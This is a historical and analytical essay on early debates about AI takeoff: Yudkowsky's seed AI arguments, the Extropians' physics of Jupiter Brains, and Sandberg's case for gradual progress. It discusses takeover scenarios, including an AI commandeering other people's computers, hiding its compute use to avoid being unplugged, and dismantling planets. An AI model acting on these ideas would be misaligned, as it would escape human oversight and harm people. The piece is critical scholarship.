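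Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the estimates for hunting societies are necessarily rough. Finney raised another difficulty when Hanson's prediction of a new growth mode reached the Extropians list in October 2004. Finney (2004) quoted Hanson's earlier conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer, and that one new technology was therefore unlikely to cause very rapid growth. This seemed to conflict with Hanson's later expectation that uploads or something similar would do so. The exception Hanson made in 1998, for a technology that greatly raises the returns on investment, may resolve the conflict. Employers can copy an uploaded worker, and an economy that can make more workers as easily as it makes more machines has far more that is worth investing in.

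## The case for a sudden jump from one project, 2000 to 2003

When the 1998 exchange ended, Hanson still had no answer to his question about how fast a self-improving AI would improve, and Yudkowsky had disowned his own two equations. Over the next four years, Yudkowsky instead wrote several long documents proposing a design for a seed AI, a term he coined, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. They described the parts the program would need, the order in which a team might build them, and what would happen once the program could work on itself.

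### From an AI industry to a private team

The lone project appears only at the end of the earliest of these documents, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999, revised until 2001). Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted to spread the work as widely as possible. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare. Businesses would use the result to find bugs and cut the cost of software, and an industry would grow up around it, as one had around Linux.

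The products would get steadily more capable. An intelligent debugger would come first, then a compiler that could understand and speed up its own code, and later AI modules that learned to link themselves together. After that, a central project, Elisson, would turn the best available version into a seed AI. If the machines in the Singularity Institute's basement were too small, the team would spend a couple of million dollars to rent a supercomputer for a few days. On this plan, the world would have had many intermediate systems before any sudden jump.

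Yudkowsky soon dropped most of this. After founding the Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete and that he had compressed the timeline into three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. He kept the original strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, citing his own paper, not a working program. Yudkowsky (2000) had announced the first version of that paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in *SITE* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The case for a jump from one small team therefore depended heavily on his theory being right.

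### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) is a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. It builds on the theory in his *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, from the same year. Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology about as fast as physics allows, which would give it nearly absolute physical power over the world.

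Yudkowsky thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely outcome, but he also argued for preparing for one as a matter of engineering caution. He pointed out that someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge should assume light traffic, while the engineer should assume heavy traffic and a lot of trucks. Similarly, a designer of safe AI should prepare for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, even if a cautious forecaster would expect months or years.

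Yudkowsky never set out the whole argument as a numbered proof, but put together from these documents it runs roughly as follows:

1. A small team builds a program in which all the parts of a general intelligence work together, though crudely. This assumes that people can design such a mind deliberately, and that it will show some intelligence long before it is finished.
2. The program starts to improve its own code, so skill at programming has to come early, before the program matches people at most other things.
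3. The improvements make it better at making improvements. Better code has to produce better thinking, and not just the same thinking at a higher speed.
4. The program stops needing its programmers. Each round of improvements has to put enough new ones within reach to keep the process going.
5. It passes through the human range and far beyond before anyone can respond, which requires short rounds, enough hardware and no barrier near the human level.
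6. It gains power over the physical world before any other project catches up. Here the assumptions are that a superintelligence could quickly develop powerful technology, and that the project's lead is longer than the climb.

Yudkowsky (2002) compared human design with evolution to argue that a team could build a crude but complete mind. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his chapter for a book on general AI, noted that evolution can add a part only if it is useful straight away, so our ancestors became very complex long before they became generally intelligent. A human designer can plan several parts that are useless separately and add them all at once, so the first AI might be a very poor but complete mind that then helps to build the rest.

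He insisted that programmers couldn't take a shortcut by starting with something unintelligent and waiting for it to improve itself, because self-improvement becomes useful only when there is some intelligence to apply. He also allowed that some barrier might prevent humans from ever designing a thinking system, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can specify one. But if people could build an AI equal to themselves, he thought it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that this AI could never learn to improve its own source code, since its builders had already solved that programming problem. This is a strong argument that AI could eventually do AI research, but it doesn't establish how much that research would achieve.

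### What a software mind would have going for it

The same chapter lists advantages that a mind made of software might have over a brain. The most obvious is speed. According to Yudkowsky, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip can execute billions of steps a second, one after another. At two billion steps a second, a chip takes about three seconds to execute as many sequential steps as a neuron can in a year.

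But the brain does an enormous number of operations at once. If each firing of each of its 100 trillion synapses counts as one operation, a chip doing one operation per step would need almost four months to reproduce one second of a brain with every synapse firing at its maximum rate. Yudkowsky accepted that a brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002. He expected simple, routine thinking to run much faster in an AI, and thought its full intelligence might too, given enough hardware or good enough code.

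The second advantage Yudkowsky saw for an AI was access to its own workings. People can reflect on their thoughts but not on their individual neurons, and they have no sense organ for computer code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. An AI might have something like a visual cortex for code, which could make it better than people at programming while it was still worse at most other things. He pointed to optimising compilers, which already outdid most human work at the lowest level of code because they were fast and not subject to boredom.

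A software mind can also acquire new hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that our ancestors' prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold relative to that of other primates over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers become six times as powerful in 3.9 years. A project that announced an impressive result might not have to wait, because new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much computing power at once.

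In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that delay would make the jump bigger, because the longer people take to develop AI, the more computing power there will be when they succeed. A takeoff could then start at a lower level of intelligence and would go faster. This extends his 1998 point about the spare computing power that a clumsy first design would have. The argument works well if the decisive idea arrives late and somebody tries it on a machine far larger than it needs. If researchers have been using the full capacity of the biggest available machines at every stage, the AI would have less unused power to draw on, although it could still gain by using the power more efficiently.

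Finally, software can be copied. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom noted that once someone has built one artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware, so such minds could quickly become very numerous. Yudkowsky was more interested in combining them, since AIs could share memories and skills directly. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, and he thought that a project might therefore never choose to divide its hardware among several minds.

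He warned that not all of the advantages of ordinary software would carry over to a real AI, which he said was no more a computer program than a human is a cell. A mind might get bored even if the programs it is built from never do. Even if every advantage did carry over, most would only let each round of self-improvement take less time or fewer resources, and would have much less effect on how many worthwhile improvements there are to find.

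### Weak and strong self-improvement

Hanson had argued in 1998 that human culture already improves itself and hasn't exploded. In his considered reply, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In both, an improver works on a store of content. In a weakly self-improving process, the content grows and each addition makes the next one easier, but the improver stays the same. He classed human culture and biological evolution as weak because, as he had already told Hanson, neither human brains nor natural selection got any cleverer along the way. In a strongly self-improving process, the new content also makes the improver more intelligent.

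Suppose knowledge grows by a certain fraction every year and intelligence determines the fraction. Human brains keep it at, say, 3 per cent, so knowledge grows exponentially. In a seed AI the fraction would change. If it started at a hundredth of 1 per cent, the program would look inert, and its programmers would do almost all the work. If it later rose to 3 per cent, then 30, then 300, growth would be much faster than exponential.

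On 27 February 2002, in an SL4 discussion of the milestones for a seed AI, Yudkowsky quoted his own warning that analogies with culture and evolution are unsafe in either direction. He wrote that strong self-improvement might be slower than exponential in its early stages and faster than exponential in its later ones. He thus allowed that a seed AI could spend years making less progress than an ordinary research programme.

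He was replying to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been chief technology officer of the company Webmind. Goertzel had described three levels of self-modification:

- A human brain has fixed low-level learning mechanisms, but it can learn better ways of learning and of representing what it knows.
- An "uber-brain" could also insert new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals.
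- A brain of the most radical kind could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky classed the human brain's learning as weak self-improvement and the other two cases as strong. He compared the uber-brain to a mind that consciously edits its own cognitive content, and the brain that rebuilds itself to one that edits its source code. The first comparison doesn't fit very well, because a new neurotransmitter is hardly cognitive content.

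Goertzel had said that someone could put his levels into mathematical form, and that he might do it the following month. Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, was sceptical. Almost any reasonably complex system can in principle compute anything that another can, he wrote, so the levels can differ only in efficiency. To demonstrate a difference, Goertzel would have to pick some relevant tasks, define a measure of efficiency, and prove that one kind of system must take longer than another, which is almost impossible for most systems and most tasks.

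Szegedy was right that nobody had shown that a mind gains more from rewriting its bottom level than from learning better methods at the top. His point does little to weaken the case for a fast takeoff, because that case is about efficiency. If an AI can do in an hour what would otherwise take it a century, it hardly matters that it could eventually have done the same thing more slowly. But the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement can't show that gains this large exist.

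### The milestones of August 2001

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), posted to SL4 on 5 August, described how a team might get from nothing to a takeoff. At the first milestone, the parts of the AI work separately. At the second, they work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, meaning that the programmers choose the thought in advance and then debug the system until the thought occurs.

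After that, the work would divide into three tracks. On the first, the AI would learn to form symbols. The programmers might write the concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and see whether the AI could form it again from experience. Later they might try the same with "three" and then "number". On the second track, the AI would combine symbols into thoughts, starting with fixed patterns that had a few blanks to fill in. On the third, it would learn to have a thought at the right moment and follow it with another. Yudkowsky guessed that someone could teach the AI to play tic-tac-toe partway through this work. Throughout, simple rules would improve other simple rules in the background, as they had in EURISKO.

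He grouped the whole project into three stages:

1. The team reaches for general intelligence, and any self-modification is unintelligent.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand and modify its own design. At the end of this stage it "drops" from Flare, the high-level language in which people wrote it, into machine code that it has written for itself.
3. The AI's skills, especially at design, rise to the human level, or it gets more hardware, until the Singularity.

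Once the AI has written its own machine code, the programmers can no longer work on it in the usual way. Yudkowsky thought the remaining work would be more like teaching than programming. He expected this last stage to go faster than the other two, even if it took more human effort in total, because people would be giving advice instead of writing code.

The post also defines hard takeoff in an unusual way, without a timescale. Yudkowsky wrote that the term means the AI has begun to climb a self-improvement curve that needs no significant additional human input and does not halt until it has passed human intelligence by a significant margin. By this definition, a program that improved itself without help for forty years and became a superintelligence would have had a hard takeoff, but one that got there in a week only because a thousand engineers kept supplying it with ideas would not. Some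 of the later confusion about the term started with Yudkowsky, its most prominent user, who had given one seven weeks earlier. *Creating Friendly AI* put a hard takeoff at "weeks or hours" in one place and at "days or hours" in another.

Another drawback of the definition is that nobody can apply it at the time, because a curve that will reach superintelligence looks the same at first as one that will soon flatten out. Yudkowsky had in effect admitted this in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he proposed an alarm for any self-improving program. If a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day suddenly makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it should stop improving itself and call the programmers. If it makes another 1,000 anyway, it should save its state and shut down. He wanted the program to check the total after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour. A program that started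 at its normal rate and doubled its pace every hour would set off the alarm in the eleventh hour. Without the alarm, it would make more than a million improvements by the end of the fifteenth. He said any given alert would almost certainly be false, since most such bursts would peter out.

Yudkowsky gave different answers for different purposes about when a hard takeoff would start. He said a cautious forecaster should assume that human-style intelligence would take a huge amount of work in the last stage, while anyone responsible for safety should assume that a takeoff could begin in either of the earlier ones. He himself thought it would probably start after the AI had a human style of intelligence but well before it was fully equivalent to a human.

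Yudkowsky admitted that although he knew how to do many things that he thought should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, he didn't know which of them were necessary. An AI, with its other advantages, might manage without a component that humans need to think, so he couldn't promise that nothing would happen until the team had built that component. He had applied the same reasoning to EURISKO in *Creating Friendly AI*. He thought Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk by switching it on. He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered that risk, whereas the physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

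This is a good reason for care, but it doesn't show that a takeoff was likely. If nobody knows which components are necessary, a list of supposedly sufficient ones might leave out some that are needed as well as include some that aren't.

### Passing the human level

More had suggested in 1998 that an AI might improve itself for a while and then stall near the human level. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that it would probably speed up there. He took it as a historical fact that Cro-Magnons were better computer programmers than Neanderthals, meaning that a fairly small difference between brains can make a large difference to what people can do. If an AI's programming ability jumps at about the same point, its intelligence will be rising steeply as it reaches the human range. He admitted that he was partly hoping and guessing. If the AI did stall there, the Institute would have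 to "grit our teeth" and tell the public.

By 2002 Yudkowsky had a more general argument. He wrote that humans are merely the first species clever enough to have a culture and ask about the limits of intelligence, and are not at any natural limit themselves. Because AI has different hardware and designers, he thought it would be too great a coincidence if its progress stopped at exactly our level. He also expected an AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses to be quite unlike a person's. He concluded that AI could stay well below or well above the human level for a long time, but not at it.

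The coincidence argument gives us good reason not to expect AI to stop at the human level, but very little reason to expect it to pass that level quickly. If an AI's abilities are very uneven, it may be superhuman at arithmetic, average at programming and hopeless at running a business, and remain similarly uneven for decades. It would never be equivalent to a human, as Yudkowsky predicted, but there would be no sudden jump either.

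Bostrom gave a shorter and more cautious version of the case in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It seemed to him much harder to get from the technology of the day to human-level AI than to get from there to superintelligence. A long wait might therefore be followed by a very quick final stage, perhaps lasting days rather than years. He presented this as a possibility and called it the singularity hypothesis.

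Bostrom's comparison has some merit. Whoever reaches human-level AI can make thousands of copies of it and set them to work on the next step, which nobody can do beforehand. But researchers would no longer have a working example to study, as they do when trying to reach human level. His claim is also mainly about speed, so it could be true even if no single project made the jump alone. If fifty laboratories reached human-level AI in the same month, they might all have superintelligence by the next.

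### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument does not depend on most of its assumptions being exactly right. If people need another century to build the first crude mind, the jump comes later, and Yudkowsky's hardware argument implies that it would be larger. If programming ability develops late, the jump starts from a higher level. If nanotechnology proves difficult, a superintelligence may still emerge, but it would be limited to existing computers.

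The argument depends on each round of improvements opening up enough new ones to keep the process going without human help. Otherwise, the AI would improve for a while and then get stuck until its programmers found further improvements. Progress would depend on how quickly people had ideas, there would be many intermediate systems to sell, and other laboratories would have time to copy them. There would be little prospect of a fast, discontinuous and local change by this route.

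Yudkowsky had surprisingly little to support this assumption. He described four levels of self-improvement in a program. At the first, the program applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more to do, as a compiler does. At the second, more computing power produces further improvements, but linear gains require exponentially more of it. At the third, the program can always see plenty of small improvements, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. At the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds too. He remarked that he had left out the obvious next level, where progress continues indefinitely without programmers, because the subject was taboo in AI research.

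When he did discuss that step, he compared it to a row of dominoes. Whether the first domino knocks down two others or the whole row depends on how they are arranged, and can't be predicted from the first domino's size. He then wrote that we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lies, or how fast progress would be after it. He meant this as a warning to people who assumed the point was far away, but it applies equally to his own belief that an ultrarapid takeoff was most likely.

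Even if each improvement leads to another, the process can be slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later work on the mathematics of the problem, emphasises the generation time, which is the time each round of improvement takes. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which wouldn't happen if the AI had to run long experiments or wait for new chips.

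### How the forecasts turned out

*The Plan to Singularity* gives the most specific dates from an advocate of the jump. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a seed AI that would reach the Singularity, and said that 2005 would be better. No such AI existed by either date. He said that he was not giving the most likely date. He wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he warned that people couldn't count on having until 2020. Nanotechnology weapons hadn't arrived by 2020 either, so missing the deadline turned out not to matter. In 1998 he had claimed that he could build a transhuman AI within five years if he had the resources, which he never received.

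Of the earlier and more widely quoted forecasts, Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has a few years left, as does the period in Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. These dates are a weak test of the jump itself, since people can be badly wrong about when a takeoff will start and still be right about how long it will take.

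Yudkowsky was sure that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of brilliant, original design, and that a few simple principles with a lot of hardware or knowledge would not be enough. The strongest AI systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, which is much closer to the approach he rejected. He has since described everything he wrote up to 2002 as completely obsolete.

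This affects his argument as well as his record, because he expected the AI to understand itself by reading code that people had written and explained to it. Most of what a trained network can do depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote and people only partly understand. Such a system can still help design and train its successor, but the loop then includes long and expensive training runs. A Scientific American article treats whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself as the question that matters for superintelligence, and reports disagreement over how short the final leap might be.

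He was more accurate about a stage he thought the plan could do without. In the section on "ubiquitous AI", he imagined that most ordinary programming would consist of telling an AI in natural language what one wanted, though he wasn't sure this would happen. Many programmers now work roughly this way, and they began doing so before any superintelligence existed.

For the last step, he expected a superintelligent AI to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine in the Institute's basement. This forecast remains untested, and he added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong. An error of a factor of a thousand would turn a couple of days into more than five years.

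## The matter, energy and time a Jupiter Brain would need

Even if the seed AI argument is right and a program in somebody's basement becomes superintelligent on the machines its builders already own, it would still be far from a literal Jupiter Brain. It could get more hardware by taking over other people's computers and then by having factories make new ones, but eventually it would have to turn planets into computers. Between 1998 and 2002, people on the Extropians list argued about how far and how quickly it could expand within the limits of physics.

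### Borrowing the Internet

In May 2001, Spike Jones asked the list whether the world's computers were good enough for a fast Singularity if someone created a seed AI that year. Yudkowsky replied that the Internet already had enough computing power for transhumanity. Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, was baffled that so many knowledgeable people believed this. He argued that most programs can't make good use of computers joined by slow links, because their parts constantly need each other's results. As a project adds machines, its speed peaks and then falls, and Rogers expected an AI on the Internet to peak very early.

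In a simple model, adding machines eventually slows a job down. Suppose 5 per cent of the job has to run on one machine and the rest can be divided evenly among any number of machines, but coordination adds 0.01 per cent of the original running time for each machine. The best number of machines is then about 100, which finish the job 14 times faster than one machine. A thousand machines are less than seven times faster than one. If a slow network makes coordination take a hundred times longer, the best number is about ten, which are four times faster than one.

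Yudkowsky answered that a mature seed AI would adapt. He suggested that if humans had evolved to write code, they might think it impossible to filter trillions of photons into a picture of moving objects, which people do without effort. An AI on the Internet could send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest fast thought would be no larger than before, but it could have a huge number of small fast thoughts, or very slow large ones.

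He put this in terms of a quantity called S, which came from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, defined it as

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time),

or the number of processing cycles that go by while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. For two computers a tenth of a second apart, each running a billion cycles a second, S is 100 million. Yudkowsky accepted that parts of a mind on the Internet would be cut off from each other for millions of cycles or more, but said that this told nobody how much worse the mind would think.

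Rogers argued that any AI would need closely interdependent data, which makes a program hard to spread across many computers. He estimated that a task taking a basement cluster a day might take years over the Internet. Another subscriber thought nobody yet knew whether a superhuman mind could run on such a network, but pointed out that an AI couldn't start if it needed the Internet's computers to become superhuman and needed to be superhuman to use them. As a way out, the subscriber suggested that the AI might need to be superhuman only at designing software.

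Yudkowsky and Rogers agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the Internet, and later conceded that some thoughts would not fit there. Rogers thought a usable AI in a basement was perfectly feasible. If Rogers was right, a new AI could not multiply its abilities overnight by stealing computer time, but it could still become superintelligent on a good local cluster.

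### Delay and heat

Sandberg's paper includes a worked design for a Jupiter Brain named Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its mass is 1.8 times that of the Earth and less than a hundredth that of Jupiter. Sandberg estimated that the pressure inside a ball of diamond would break its chemical bonds once the radius passed about 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus could not be much bigger. A material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take longer to cross it. Almost all of Zeus is wiring, and its processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

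Light takes about 0.47 seconds to cross the diameter of Jupiter and 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus. Whether this delay matters depends on how fast the mind thinks. Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind at normal speed could be 30,000 kilometres across before the delays slowed it down. But a mind that thought a million times faster would experience the half-second delay across Jupiter as more than five days. Zeus's processors switch every trillionth of a second, so its S is about 40 billion.

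A machine like this might resemble a civilisation whose members write to each other more than it resembles one person. Sandberg thought it could still be a single mind if it had enough layers, with fast local systems handling most tasks and slow ones intervening occasionally. He compared this to the way humans consciously take credit for actions that faster systems in them began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Hanson had asked in October 1998 whether one big mind was the best use of the material. When a list member wrote that tiny posthumans wouldn't stand a chance against a Jupiter Brain, Hanson replied that the fair comparison was between the Jupiter Brain and a group of posthumans that cost the same, which might be 10^30 of them weighing a gram each.

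Heat is a harder problem than delay. A ball's volume grows with the cube of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square, so a bigger computer has less surface per watt of heat. If the ball gives off P watts per cubic metre and can't get hotter than 1,000 kelvin, Sandberg's formula gives a maximum radius of 170/P kilometres. A human brain gives off about 20 watts from 1.4 litres, or about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball of computer producing heat at this rate per cubic metre could have a radius of only 12 metres, though separate radiators would raise that limit.

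Zeus gets around the limit by doing almost nothing that produces heat. It runs at 4 kelvin and gives off 10^10 watts, about as much power as ten large power stations generate. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A reversible computer can in principle avoid releasing this heat by never erasing anything, but in practice it has to erase some bits to correct errors and to deal with an unpredictable outside world. Zeus's power use therefore stays low mainly if it interacts little with its surroundings.

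Robert Bradbury, a technology writer, thought the idea was out of date. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) objected that an object the size of Jupiter can't use all the power of a star without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed a "Matrioshka Brain", named after the nested Russian dolls, in which layers of computers surround a star. Each layer runs on the waste heat of the layer inside it, so the outer layers are colder and slower. He conceded that a Jupiter Brain might be quicker for some problems, and would work well if a solar system had only a few of them.

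The price of a Matrioshka Brain is distance. Bradbury wrote that the radiators for its coldest layers would have to be beyond the outer planets, so a signal would need more than eight hours to cross it. Sandberg's paper has a similar trade-off in Uranos, a swarm of computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance. Messages between distant parts of Uranos take 11 minutes on average, but on his figures it can erase about thirty trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus. (His text gives a ratio of 10^22, which doesn't match the figures beside it.)

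### Taking Jupiter apart

Self-copying machinery is the only plausible way to build a Jupiter Brain quickly. Jupiter has a mass of 1.9 × 10^27 kilograms. A one-kilogram machine that kept doubling would reach that mass after 91 doublings, because 2^91 is about 2.5 × 10^27. This would take less than four days at one doubling an hour, and 91 years at one a year. Building a machine as small as Zeus instead would save only seven or eight doublings.

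These times assume that the machines never run short of material or energy. But the material is at the bottom of a very deep gravity well. The energy needed to pull apart a ball of uniform density is

E = 3GM²/5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. For Jupiter this gives about 2 × 10^36 joules, which is the whole output of the Sun for roughly 170 years. The real planet is denser in the middle, so it might need a quarter more. In 1960 Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, gave a figure of 10^37 joules, or 800 years of sunlight, for taking a planet of this size apart and rearranging it.

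Energy would therefore limit the growth long before the planet ran out. Lifting an average kilogram out of Jupiter takes about a billion joules. If the machinery doubled every hour, it would be using the Sun's entire output after about 70 doublings, or three days, when its mass was about a fiftieth of the Moon's. Lifting out the rest of Jupiter would then take 170 years, however fast the machines could copy themselves.

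Bradbury had made similar estimates in July 1999. He thought it would take 11 days to dismantle Mercury and harvest the Sun's whole output with the material. After that, Saturn would take 60 years and Jupiter 600, which fits the figure above if about 30 per cent of the power went into lifting material. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, found 11 days "awfully swift" and asked how anyone would turn raw power into the coordinated dismantling of a planet. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial civilisations, describes one proposed method, Dyson's scheme for spinning up a planet until its equator flies off into space. For the Earth, this would happen at about one turn every 100 minutes.

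An AI could avoid the lifting by reorganising Jupiter where it is. Most of the planet is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials, but Bradbury thought the core held about ten Earth masses of heavier, more useful material. Breaking every chemical bond in ten Earth masses of diamond would take about 4 × 10^33 joules, or less than four months of the Sun's output. But the waste heat has to leave through the surface. At 1,000 kelvin, Jupiter's surface would radiate only a hundred-thousandth as much power as the Sun. Radiating 4 × 10^33 joules would take about 33,000 years, and more than 300 years even if 99 per cent of the energy went back into new bonds.

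With fusion, the Sun's output would no longer limit the speed of the work. Turning hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, so fusing less than two millionths of Jupiter would release enough to lift the rest. But finishing in a year would take 170 times the power of the Sun, and if only 1 per cent of that became waste heat, radiators at 1,000 kelvin would need nearly 200,000 times the surface area of Jupiter. It is hard to see how anyone could build a literal Jupiter Brain in days or weeks under the known laws of physics.

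### Bradbury and Leitl on the physical takeoff

In May 2002, Bradbury used the same kind of reasoning to question a hard takeoff, "at least in the physical realm". However smart AIs become, he wrote, they still have to get material out of gravity wells and find the energy to move it around the solar system. Unless they could invent "magic physics", he expected humanity to have at least a thousand years to adapt gradually.

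Some people on the list did not treat known physics as final. After reading a news item that seemed to remove the limits black holes set on Jupiter Brains, Yudkowsky (1999) cheerfully imagined in *TECH* folding the brains up inside little pockets of space. But nobody can calculate with undiscovered laws, and Leitl used only known physics in his answer to Bradbury.

Leitl agreed that there were kinetic limits, which restrict how fast a process can run even when it has enough energy. He also expected bottlenecks, since some technologies might need the full output of a star to work at all. But exponential growth becomes very fast by present standards, he wrote, and machines would start with small rocks that are already spread out and easy to lift. It would "not take many years to dim the Sun". Starting with smaller bodies does greatly reduce the energy needed. A column in Communications of the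 ACM puts the energy needed to blow Mercury apart at 2 × 10^30 joules, which is about a millionth of Jupiter's figure and an hour and a half of the Sun's output.

Corbin (2002) accepted that the Earth's iron core was safe for a while, but asked Bradbury why a superintelligent AI couldn't transform the planet's surface within days or weeks. Leitl thought the top few metres of soil held enough fuel to do it in days. Bradbury replied that this assumed nobody would resist, and that the AI would first have to design its "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible. He cited an estimate by Drexler that atoms can fill a single cubic nanometre in 10^148 ways, far too many for any AI to search in a few days. Leitl answered that a design can be very useful without being the best, and that physical constraints rule out most of the options.

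Leitl was right about the search, since engineers never examine every possible arrangement of atoms before building something. But he also thought people could make computronium with existing technology after about a decade of research. If an AI needed even a hundredth of that time, the fast growth would not begin for more than a month.

Bradbury (2002) also objected that people would notice a very powerful AI and could unplug it. He argued that it would have to be concentrated in one place to avoid delays, so it would draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. He allowed that it might hide by taking 1 per cent of the time of every computer on the planet. If Rogers was right about the Internet, an AI that hid this way would be slow.

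In the same message, Bradbury calculated that an asteroid with a radius of one kilometre contains enough material for 4.2 × 10^20 human brain equivalents, before allowing for power and cooling. This figure seriously weakens his own estimate of a thousand years. Allowing for power could reduce it greatly, since the sunlight falling on such an asteroid at the Earth's distance from the Sun would run about 200 million brains at the 20 watts a human brain uses. But 200 million is still a very large number of minds from one small asteroid, and better computers or wider solar panels would support many more.

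So the limits on rebuilding planets have very little to do with how suddenly a mind could become superintelligent. An AI that improved its own code might go from below human ability to far above it on a fixed set of machines. Bradbury's argument shows that the solar system would take longer to rebuild, but it doesn't show that people would stay in charge for a thousand years.

### The need for molecular manufacturing

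An abrupt superintelligence's next steps would depend on how fast it could make things. Corbin's timescale of days or weeks and Leitl's scenario of transformed soil both assume molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build products, including copies of themselves, from molecules. Leitl specified that he meant technologies developed in a Singularity "hot spot" so far ahead of everywhere else that it ruled completely.

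Finney had raised a practical doubt about this in July 1999. Bradbury had passed on a remark by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that most nanoscale manufacturing would need only 10 to 15 kinds of part, meaning chemical elements. Finney thought this was misleading, because the machines would work with many different molecular building blocks and tools. These would probably have to be made by ordinary bulk chemistry, so the assembler would be one part of a large and complicated system. The doubling time that matters is that of the whole system, including its chemical plants and power supply.

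The table compares doubling times, ignoring the energy limits above. The last column starts from a trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of everything people have built, so it needs only 41 doublings.

| Doubling time | To Jupiter's mass from 1 kg | To Jupiter's mass from a trillion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.8 days | 1.7 days |
| 2 weeks | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 91 years | 41 years |
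| 6.3 years (Hanson's figure for the industrial economy) | about 570 years | about 260 years |

There is still very little research on which row is realistic. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build nanotechnology or a sphere of solar collectors around the Sun. They consider the argument that fruit fly populations can double in days weak evidence about what AI could do. The one public exception they could think of is work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

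If Binder is right, an AI might not need molecular manufacturing to transform the physical world within a few years, but it would need a great many robots and space for them. Doing so within days of first appearing in a basement would require molecular machines, which nobody has built.

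## The case for a gradual path through many intermediate systems

Physics might limit what a superintelligence could build in a week, but people who doubted that intelligence itself would jump suddenly needed other arguments. Anders Sandberg offered four in June 2001, on a panel at EXTRO-5, the Extropy Institute's conference. Foresight Institute's *extro 5 shaping things to come* gives the place and dates as San Jose, 15 to 17 June, and lists "Machine Intelligence-Threat or Opportunity?" as the first theme. More (2001), in *EXTRO-5*, had asked the Extropians that March for advice on speakers. He was planning two discussions on this theme, one on making superintelligence friendly and the other on the question "Can we keep up with AIs by integrating with technology?"

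According to a July report on the conference, Sandberg argued for a soft takeoff. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur working on general AI, replied that the takeoff would be hard, and Marc Stiegler, a software engineer and novelist, proposed an alternative to both.

### Sandberg's reasons

Sandberg pointed out that very few researchers were working on general intelligence. Specialised systems were also more effective than general ones, and general learners need longer training because of what statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off. Evolution also shows no strong trend towards general intelligence, which one might expect to see if general intelligence were easy to reach and always worth having.

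Kurzweil (2001) expected the Singularity to involve a whole society, much like the rush onto the Internet. That rush seemed sudden to most people who lived through it. But *The Law of Accelerating Returns* noted that the Internet had grown from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and nobody could miss it. A takeoff like this could feel abrupt and still be continuous, and millions of people would own the machines involved.

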